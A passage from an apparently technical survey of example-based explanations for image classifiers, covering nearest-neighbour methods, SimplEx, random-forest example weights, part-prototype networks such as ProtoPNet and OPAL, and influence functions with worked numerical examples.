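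Some of this agreement comes from COLE's design. When there are several classes, COLE uses the network's prediction for the new case to decide which class's contributions to compute, which favours neighbours with the same predicted class. High agreement means that the twin's prediction will rarely differ from the network's, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on whatever the cases visibly share. Poché and colleagues add that researchers have questioned whether techniques for estimating contributions capture a network's internal process at all, and that doubt applies to COLE too.

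The retrieved cases don't affect the network's predictions, which would be the same without its twin. Kenny and Keane accept this and call their approach closer to justification than to transparency. In one of their examples, the network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest cases were 0s that looked somewhat like 6s, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

### Letting the neighbours vote at every layer

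Papernot and McDaniel avoid choosing one layer by searching all of them. Their deep k-nearest neighbours method finds the $k$ nearest training points at each layer and counts how many have a label other than a candidate class $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \lambda} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \lambda \text{ with a label other than } j\}.$$

The method decides whether a count is high by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled items kept out of training. The support for class $j$, written $p_j(x)$, is the fraction of calibration items whose count for their true label is at least $\alpha(x, j)$. The method predicts the class with the most support. It calls that support the prediction's credibility and defines confidence as 1 minus the support for the class with the second most support.

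Suppose the method searches three layers for 75 neighbours each, and 200 of the 225 labels are "robin", 20 are "wood thrush" and 5 are other species. The count of neighbours with a different label is 25 for "robin" and 205 for "wood thrush". If 300 of 750 calibration photographs have counts of at least 25, and 15 have counts of at least 205, the prediction is "robin" with a credibility of 0.40 (300/750) and a confidence of 0.98 (1 − 15/750). A credibility of 0.40 is quite ordinary, because 40% of the calibration photographs had no more support than this one. A photograph of a teapot might get a credibility near zero for every species.

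On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the vote's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the digit classifier pictures of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the original network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. But the two numbers are on different scales, and ordinary pictures of house numbers also had credibilities across the whole range. Low credibility is a reason to look more closely at an input, but it does not prove that the input is unlike the training data.

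Disagreement between layers can also expose images that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. The neighbours of such an image often have the correct label in early layers but the wrong one in later layers. Under one such attack on the traffic-sign classifier, the neighbours' vote was right 74.5% of the time and the network was right 3% of the time. Under another, the vote was right 13.6% of the time and the network 6.5%.

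Here the retrieved cases do take part in the decision, because their labels replace the network's final prediction. They explain the new classifier, and explain the original network only where the two agree. With 75 neighbours per layer, a user who sees ten sees only a small part of the vote.

### Rebuilding a case from stored examples

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, try to account for the whole embedding of a case instead of listing what lies near it. Their method, SimplEx, starts from a set of stored examples that the user chooses, called the corpus. It looks for the mixture of their embeddings $h_c$ that comes closest to the embedding $h$ of the new case:

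$$\min_{w} \Big\lVert h - \sum_c w_c h_c \Big\rVert \quad \text{with } w_c \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

With photographs A, B and C as the corpus, weights of 4/9, 2/9 and 3/9 reproduce the embedding (2, 3) exactly. The same weights reproduce the robin score, since $\tfrac{4}{9}(1.3) + \tfrac{2}{9}(4.6) + \tfrac{3}{9}(2.1) = 2.3$, whereas a plain average of the three photographs would give 2.67. The weights carry over to the score because it is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so SimplEx has to use the last layer before the class scores. When no mixture fits exactly, the remaining distance (the residual) measures how much of the case the corpus cannot reproduce.

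SimplEx reproduced embeddings and scores almost perfectly with mixtures of about five examples, both for a classifier of deaths from prostate cancer and for one of handwritten digits. Averages of the $k$ nearest neighbours were less accurate, and they got worse once $k$ was large enough to include irrelevant cases. However, the SimplEx weights are not always unique. With a large corpus, two different sets of patients might reproduce the same case equally well, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer one set as the explanation.

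SimplEx also scores the features of each corpus example. It gradually changes a baseline input into the example and adds up how far each feature moves the embedding toward the new case. Crabbé and colleagues tested these scores by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in the corpus digits. When they removed only a few pixels, those chosen by SimplEx scores increased the residual more than those chosen with integrated gradients, an established method.

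The corpus examples take no part in the decision, and the network need not have seen them in training. In one demonstration, a classifier trained on American prostate cancer patients misclassified a British patient. When the case was rebuilt from a corpus of 1,000 American patients, the pieces came from very similar people, all of whom the model had classified correctly, so the prediction looked sound. When the corpus was 1,000 British patients, the explanation of the same prediction gave the most weight to someone the model had misclassified, so a doctor had reason to doubt it.

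### Weights that add up to the prediction

For some classifiers, the prediction is exactly a weighted sum of training labels. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, uses this fact about random forests. If $y_i$ is 1 when training point $i$ belongs to a class and 0 when it does not, a forest of $T$ trees gives that class the probability

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{b_{i,t}}{\sum_j b_{j,t}},$$

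where $b_{i,t}$ is the number of times that point $i$ occurs in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$. (A point can occur more than once because each tree trains on a random sample that may contain repeats.) Suppose there are two trees. In the first, the new bird reaches a leaf with two robins and a thrush, and in the second a leaf with one of the same robins and a different thrush. The robin in both leaves has a weight of $\tfrac12(\tfrac13 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac{5}{12}$ and the other robin has $\tfrac{2}{12}$, so the probability of "robin" is $\tfrac{7}{12}$.

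These training points do take part in the decision, but there can be thousands of them. In a forest of 500 trees trained on handwritten digits, an average of 5,847 images had some weight in each prediction, and the ten with the most weight together had less than 5% of the total. Boström changes the classifier so that only the top ten count, with their weights scaled up to add to 1. The modified forest was 97.4% accurate, compared with 97.2% for the full forest. The ten images fully account for the modified forest's vote, but not for the original's.

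Exact weights also differ from leave-one-out effects. The weight of $\tfrac{5}{12}$ describes how the finished forest uses a robin's label. If someone removed that robin and retrained the forest, the trees might split the data differently and send the new bird to other leaves.

Neural networks can work in a similar way if their designers replace the last step. Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, train a network to produce an embedding $h$ and then set

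$$P(y = j \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = j} e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}}.$$

This rule has the same form as the one Medin and Schaffer proposed for how people classify things. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network's on eight of nine datasets and 1.4 points lower on the ninth. The ten nearest training items alone would have given the same class as the full sum in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

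Dong and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged and classify by a vote among the $k$ nearest training embeddings, giving each label a weight of $1/k$. These weights describe the vote exactly, but not the network's own output. *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) takes separate votes on individual features. It gets a provisional class from the nearest training image, picks the features most informative about that class, finds the closest training images on each feature and predicts the most common label. It can also show which region of each image a feature responds to.

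### Whether a close neighbour shows the model's reason

The case for reading reasons from neighbours is that the network processes them in nearly the same way as the new input. At the last layer before the scores, there is a precise version of this. If a class score is $s(x) = v^\top h(x)$, then

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le \lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,$$

so two photographs with close embeddings must have similar scores. But the inequality holds whatever made the embeddings close, and for photograph A in the table it was the lawn.

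Dong and colleagues infer the network's reasons only from looking at the retrieved pictures. All ten of the blue car's neighbours at layer 14 had visible tyres and six were blue, so the paper suggests that tyres were critical to the classification and colour was secondary. But most photographs of cars show tyres, so ten cars picked at random might well have shown them too. A better test would be to change the car's colour or remove its tyres in the image and run the network again.

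Papernot and McDaniel tested why a widely used network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented this as a sign of racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the "basketball" class showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air, so either skin colour or the ball could have explained the prediction. The images helped identify the ball as something to crop out. When Papernot and McDaniel removed it, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class were all of white tennis players. The change is evidence that the ball mattered, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour.

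The difficulty remains when the classifier bases its decision on the retrieved cases. Card and colleagues concede that it is still hard to explain why their model weights the training items as it does. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats the predictions of nearest-neighbour classifiers as also needing explanation. A user may know exactly which photographs led to a bird being classified as a robin without knowing whether they counted as similar because of the birds or because of the lawns.

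## Classifiers that decide by comparing inputs with prototypes

Part-prototype models compare patches of a new image with stored patches of training images and calculate the class from those comparisons alone. A match between two patches of breast feathers is easier to interpret than a match between two whole photographs, because the patches contain little background, such as a lawn, that could explain the match. The first part-prototype model was ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. As the title suggests, it explains a classification by showing which part of the new bird looks like which part of a training bird.

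### One bird through ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell has an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and a prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 in all, for CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset of 200 bird species.

For each prototype $p$, the model measures the distance to the embedding $z$ of every cell, converts the distances into similarities, and keeps the highest:

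$$s(p) = \max_{z}\, \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products for each class.

Suppose the young robin goes through a small model with two species and two prototypes for each.

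| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest cell | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Robin: spotted breast of a young bird | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Robin: head with white marks around the eye | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Wood thrush: spotted breast | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Wood thrush: reddish-brown crown | 1.00 | 0.69 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are 4.83 for "robin" and 3.09 for "wood thrush". The probability of "robin" is then $e^{4.83}/(e^{4.83}+e^{3.09})$, or 0.85. Both species gain from the spots. Of the robin's lead of 1.7, about 1.1 comes from the heads and only 0.6 from the breasts. The model adds up these numbers to reach its answer, so there is no need to estimate contributions afterwards, as COLE does for an ordinary network. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype from its own species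 and 1.447 against one from a Brewer's sparrow.

To display a match, the program enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of values. It does the same for the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

### Tying the prototypes to real patches

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together to minimise

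$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z-p\rVert^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z-p\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the correct class of image $x_i$. The second term, the clustering cost, pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of its own class. The third, the separation cost, pushes all the image's cells away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, the young robin's resemblance to a wood thrush would take 1.5 off its robin score.

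After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any photograph. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the closest cell embedding from the training images of its class, so that every prototype is the embedding of a real patch.

Projection can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula puts the required gap between 14 and 16. A single perfect match adds only 9.2 to a class score, so the guarantee applies only to the more confident predictions.

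The third stage retrains only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero. This is meant to make a robin's score depend on its resemblance to robins, not on its lack of resemblance to other birds.

### What later designs changed

ProtoPNet cannot share a prototype between species, even if both have the same black wing. ProtoTree replaces the final layer with a decision tree, in which each branching point tests how strongly one prototype is present. It needs about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. ProtoPool keeps a pool of prototypes that classes can share and gives each class a few slots, which training gradually fills with one prototype each. It also scores a prototype by its highest similarity minus its average similarity across the image, so a prototype that matches every part of the image equally well scores low.

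PIP-Net treats each entry of the cell embeddings as a prototype instead of comparing cells with stored prototypes. It makes the entries in a cell compete, so that each cell belongs mostly to one prototype. During training, it receives two altered copies of the same image and is rewarded for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. Its final weights are all positive or zero, and it can decline to name a class if nothing matches. The training patches shown with a prediction are those that activate a prototype most strongly. They illustrate the prototype, whereas a projected patch in ProtoPNet supplies the numbers used in the comparison.

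Other researchers have used prototypes in vision transformers, which exchange information between all the patches of an image. One such version, ProtoViT, is covered in the survey *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025). It splits each prototype into smaller pieces that can shift separately, and drops the irrelevant pieces. LucidPPN, a different kind of variant, scores colour separately from shape and texture.

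*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), the newest design, returns to convolutional networks. It reserves five entries of the embedding for each class before training, and these assignments never change. Each entry takes its highest value anywhere in the image, and the model picks the class whose five entries have the highest combined value. It needs only one stage of training and no extra loss terms. Like PIP-Net, it uses training patches only as illustrations.

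The table gives each method's accuracy on the 200 bird species beside that of the same kind of network without prototypes. The ProtoPNet figures are from Chen and colleagues, who cropped the photographs to the bird, and the others are from Carretero and colleagues.

| Model | Underlying network | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
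| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| LucidPPN | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.5% | 84.2% |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |

Across the six networks that Chen and colleagues tried, using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and sometimes raised it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but also tripled the number of prototypes a reader has to look at. ProtoTree's usual accuracy of 82.2% cannot be fairly compared with these results, because its network was first trained on a large collection of wildlife photographs.

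OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons across five datasets, and was never more than a point behind. Its largest gains are probably due in part to weak baselines. The plain ResNet-152 in these experiments reached 76.0% on birds, while Chen and colleagues got 81.5% with the same architecture, though on cropped photographs. The 1.4-point gain with ConvNeXt-Tiny is a more reliable estimate. On birds, at least, classifiers can now use prototypes without losing accuracy. On dog breeds, PIP-Net was still 4.5 points behind the ordinary network.

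### When the model's similarity is not a person's

People can inspect ProtoPNet's arithmetic but not the embeddings it uses. "This looks like that" is informative only if patches that are close in the model's embedding space also look alike to people, and for the same reasons. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by trying to make patches that look different to people close in that space, and patches that look alike far apart.

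In the first experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise to move a prototype's best match to an arbitrary place in the photograph. In one example, the noise made a prototype of a bird's head match the new bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each. The best match moved for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

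Training the model on deliberately disturbed images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few users would accept.

Someone has to design such noise, and it fools most neural networks, so this experiment is weak evidence about everyday photographs. In a more realistic second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when a dataset comes from several sources. Three ProtoPNets were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the uncompressed originals. The models had evidently learned to use the compression marks, yet their explanations still displayed heads and wings, which would not have alerted a user to the compression.

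Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this problem by compressing half of all training images at random. The similarity scores became much steadier, though they still shifted somewhat when the compression marks disappeared. Accuracy was 75% to 77% on the compressed test set and 76% to 78% on the originals, close to what the models achieve without any compression.

Ordinary changes to a photograph, such as cropping and rotation, can also change which prototypes it matches. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, and two of the three most similar prototypes then belonged to other species. After they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest prototypes was a patch of background from a photograph of another species. ProtoTree followed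 the same path through its tree in both cases. However, this test used a single photograph, and Elhadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's judgements of similarity differed from ProtoTree's.

Even when people accept a match, it doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture was responsible, as with the blue car's neighbours. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture within the model, but not shape from texture. This separation lowers its score on birds by 2.7 points.

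### When the box misses the region used

Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels gives each cell a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But each convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers a cell's embedding depends on a much larger area than its square. The score for a box on a bird's head may therefore depend partly on the sky.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, devised a direct test. They find the most similar prototype, draw its box on the photograph, and leave every pixel inside the box alone. They then search for changes to the outside pixels that lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If $s$ is the score before the change and $s'$ the score after it, the result is the average of

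$$\frac{s - s'}{s}$$

over the test images. A value of zero means that the box contains everything that matters. In one example the score fell by 75%, although nothing inside the box had changed. They also measure how far the box itself moves and how much accuracy drops. Because the program searches for the most damaging change, the test shows how much the outside *can* matter, which may be more than it does in a typical photograph.

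To correct the misalignment, Sacha and colleagues run each training image through the network twice, blacking out everything outside the box the second time, and penalise any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images. They report that this improves the alignment of several existing models. The test is still in use, for instance in *ProtoQuant* (2026).

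Another fix keeps the model but replaces the box with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which works backwards through the network from a similarity score and divides it among the pixels. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues applied PRP to a ProtoPNet, it highlighted the beak of a red-breasted merganser for a prototype whose box lay on the back of the head, although both were meant to explain the same score. The model uses the score to decide, but the box and the PRP highlighting are post-hoc explanations of that score, and either can be wrong.

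Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested PRP by adding weak random noise outside the highlighted area. The results were mixed, and PRP was most reliable with PIP-Net.

Sivaprasad and colleagues avoid the enlarged grid by building COMiX on a B-cos network. For any image $x$, such a network reduces to one matrix multiplication, $W(x)\,x$, so each feature is exactly a sum of contributions from the pixels, and the highlighted region comes from the model's own calculation. However, the matrix is different for every image, so these contributions do not predict how changing the pixels would change the feature.

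### Redundant prototypes, backgrounds and mixed parts

Several prototypes for a class can show the same feature, so ten prototypes may not give ten different reasons for a classification. In the ProtoPNet that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues examined, five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed its neck. The merganser had two prototypes of the neck and two of the background. A model trained on everyday objects had three prototypes of skis for "snowmobile".

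Chen and colleagues had noticed the background patches and proposed a way to remove them. If the training patches closest to a prototype come from a mixture of classes, the prototype is probably background, and the program deletes it. Schlinge and colleagues tried this method on the bird dataset. The method removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. Schlinge and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the deleted prototypes had contributed to predictions, but the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs.

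They also counted the prototypes that responded to an average bird photograph with at least a tenth of the strongest response, and found 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net. However, only about 14 of ProtoPNet's prototypes affected the score of any one species, because over 99% of its final weights were zero. A fifth of the remaining weights were negative, so some scores still depended on what a bird did not resemble. PIP-Net had no negative weights and was the most accurate of the three, at 74.0%.

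Sharing prototypes between classes reduces redundancy, but it can lead to more prototypes that show background, since sky and water occur with many species. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on bird images and found that ProtoPool's highlighted regions overlapped the background most and ProtoPNet's least. They trained all three models under common conditions, which reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool and by about 8 for PIP-Net, so the prototypes of better-trained versions might include less background.

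A background prototype can still be a good explanation. In a PIP-Net trained to recognise skin cancer, one prototype showed coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. The model was relying on a coincidence in the dataset, and the prototype accurately showed this. ProtoPDebug lets a user mark such a prototype and adds a term to the training loss to keep the model from learning it again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can lower accuracy when the user's intuition differs from what is useful for the task, and that malicious feedback can corrupt the model.

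A prototype may also stand for different things in different images. A common measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's ten most similar patches that show the same labelled part, such as a wing. Using only the most similar patches overstates consistency. Schlinge and colleagues looked across the whole test set and found low consistency in all three models, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. A prototype that seemed to mean one thing in a single photograph usually covered several body parts across the test set. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes letting users split mixed prototypes. On artificial images of birds, this method split one prototype into two, one for a leg alone and one that still combined a red wing with a leg.

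### Part-prototype models in 2026

Elhadri and colleagues found 53 papers on part-prototype models at 17 leading venues between 2019 and 2025, 42 of which dealt with images. The number per year rose until 2023 and then fell. They suggest that the difficulty of the open problems may have slowed the field, although their search would have missed papers that do not cite ProtoPNet. They conclude that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining an ordinary network after training.

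OPAL weakens one of their reasons, accuracy, but others remain. Two training runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, so a user who retrains a model may get different explanations for the same predictions. Most models work on small images, while medical scans can have millions or billions of pixels. Researchers also have no agreed way to compare the quality of explanations, and they seldom test explanations with experts on real tasks. OPAL ranked second among prototype methods for the consistency and stability of its prototypes on the bird dataset, the only one of its five datasets with labelled body parts.

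Some of the latest work gives up the special design and looks for prototypes in a network that someone has already trained. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, multiply the embedding $h$ of each cell by a matrix $U$ that rotates it, so that each entry responds to one visual feature as far as possible. They then undo the rotation in the final weights $W$. Since $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix,

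$$(WU^\top)(Uh) = Wh,$$

and every prediction stays exactly as it was. This removes the cost in accuracy, but as Carretero and colleagues point out, such methods can only describe the features that a network already has. If an entry responds to both wings and sky, rotation may not separate them.

An earlier method, EPIC, illustrates each feature with patches from a dataset. ProDG instead uses an image generator to produce pictures that activate the feature strongly and other features weakly, so it can be used when the training data is confidential, as hospital records often are. These prototypes show what activates a feature, but they are not training examples and give no evidence of which photographs the network learned the feature from.

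## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training point

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every photograph in a training set of 50,000 would mean training 50,000 more networks. An influence function estimates these effects from the existing network. It treats deletion as a gradual reduction of a photograph's weight in the training loss to zero. Calculus gives the rate at which the predictions change as the weight starts to fall, and multiplying that rate by the full reduction in weight gives an estimate of the effect of deletion.

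### The derivation

The standard version for machine learning comes from Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, which minimise the average training loss $L(\theta)$. Now give one training point $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and find the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big\{ L(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta) \big\}.$$

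Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the existing model. Every training point already has a weight of $1/n$ in $L$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

There is usually no formula for $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ itself. But this equation has to stay true as $\epsilon$ changes, which determines how fast $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ must move. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

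$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $L$, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entries are second derivatives, which measure the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, is the matrix equivalent of dividing by the curvature.

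By the chain rule, the loss on a test point changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the rate at which the weights move. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimate for removing $z$:

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The gradient on $z$ measures how the loss on this training point changes with the weights. It is almost zero if the model already fits the point perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and small in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise the loss on the other training points. The gradient on the test point converts the weight change into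 a change in the test loss.

If the result is positive, the test loss would rise without $z$, so $z$ is helpful for this test point. If it is negative, $z$ is harmful. The mislabelled thrush counts as helpful for the young robin because retraining without it raises the loss on the robin. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to $z$, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign for removing $z$.

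### Four numbers and a mean

A simple example is a model with a single weight $\theta$, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, which is 4. The gradient on a point $x$ is $\theta - x$, so the gradient on 10 is $-6$. The second derivative is 1 for every point, so $H = 1$. The estimated change in $\theta$ from removing 10 is therefore $\tfrac14 \times (-6) = -1.5$, which gives 2.5. Refitting the model without 10 gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

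In this model, unlike in a neural network, the path between the two values has a formula:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

The influence function replaces this curve with its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$, which is $4 + 6\epsilon$. The two are close for small $\epsilon$, but removing one of the four points requires $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$, where the curve is at 2 and the tangent is at 2.5.

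There is another way to see where 2.5 comes from. Koh and Liang also estimate the effect of altering a training point, by moving its weight from $z$ to a new version $z'$:

$$\text{change in weights} \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \big( \nabla \ell(z', \hat\theta) - \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) \big).$$

The influence function gives the same change of $-1.5$ for replacing 10 with 4, which is exact because the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. A point at 4 doesn't pull a mean of 4 in either direction, but it still limits how far the other points can move the mean. When the influence function estimates the effect of removing the 10, it removes that point's pull but still counts it as one of the four points.

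Estimating the change in a test loss adds a second error. For a test value of 3, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is $4 - 3 = 1$, so the formula predicts a change of $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$. That would make the loss $-1$, which is impossible for a squared error. The loss actually stays at 0.5, because 3 is equally far from the old mean of 4 and the new mean of 2. The formula extends the slope of the loss at a mean of 4 in a straight line, but the real loss falls to zero when the mean reaches 3 and then rises again.

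The third column below shows what happens if we correct the first error and leave the second.

| Test value | Influence function | Correct mean, straight-line loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | +9 | +12 | +14 |

For 2 and 3, the two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the first makes the estimate worse.

Both errors come from the size of the change and shrink quickly in larger samples. Suppose 10 is one of 1,000 numbers whose mean is again 4. For a test value of 3, the formula predicts a change of $-0.006$ and the true change is $-0.005988$. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) describes the general statistical result that leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as the sample grows.

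### Correcting for a point's own curvature

A Newton step moves the weights to the minimum of the quadratic that best matches the loss near their current values. To estimate the effect of removing a training point, it uses the same formula as the influence function but computes the Hessian without that point. In the example, this Hessian is $\tfrac34$, so the estimate is $-1.5 / \tfrac34 = -2$, which is the true change in the mean. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that the step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the weights. The drawback is that each removal requires inverting a new Hessian, whereas an influence function uses one inverse for all removals.

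For simple models, the same correction takes little computation. The leverage $h$ of a training point, a number between 0 and 1, is its share of the curvature in the direction in which it pulls the weights. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each point's estimated effect on the weights by $1 - h$. Each of the four numbers has a leverage of $\tfrac14$, so dividing by $\tfrac34$ again turns 1.5 into 2.

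*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) has the matching result for linear regression, where $e$ is the gap between a training point's true value and its fitted value. With half squared error, removing the point raises the loss on that same point by exactly

$$\frac{e^2 h}{1-h} + \frac{e^2 h^2}{2(1-h)^2},$$

and the influence function predicts only $e^2 h$. For the 10, with $e = 6$ and $h = \tfrac14$, the exact rise is $12 + 2 = 14$ and the prediction is 9, as in the table.

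In linear regression, the average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of training points, so a large dataset can have the same high average leverage as a small one if the model has nearly as many parameters as points. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that influence functions typically underestimate the effects of removing points, especially when the number of parameters is close to the number of points. They also prove a result for logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ training points, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. The typical error in the estimated effect of removing one point scales roughly as $d/n^2$ for the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function.

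### How influence differs from similarity

Logistic regression shows what an influence function adds to a similarity search. It is a classifier with two classes, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, that gives the correct label the probability $\sigma(y\,\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. Many image classifiers end in a step of this kind, with the embedding as $x$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training point $(x, y)$, and $q_{\text{test}}$ the same probability for the test point. Substituting the gradients into the formula gives the estimated change in test loss from removing $(x, y)$:

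$$\frac{q\, q_{\text{test}}}{n}\,\big(y\, y_{\text{test}}\big)\, x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

A plain similarity search would use only $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$. The product of the labels, $y\, y_{\text{test}}$, is 1 if they match and $-1$ if they differ. For a given test photograph, $q_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every training point, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

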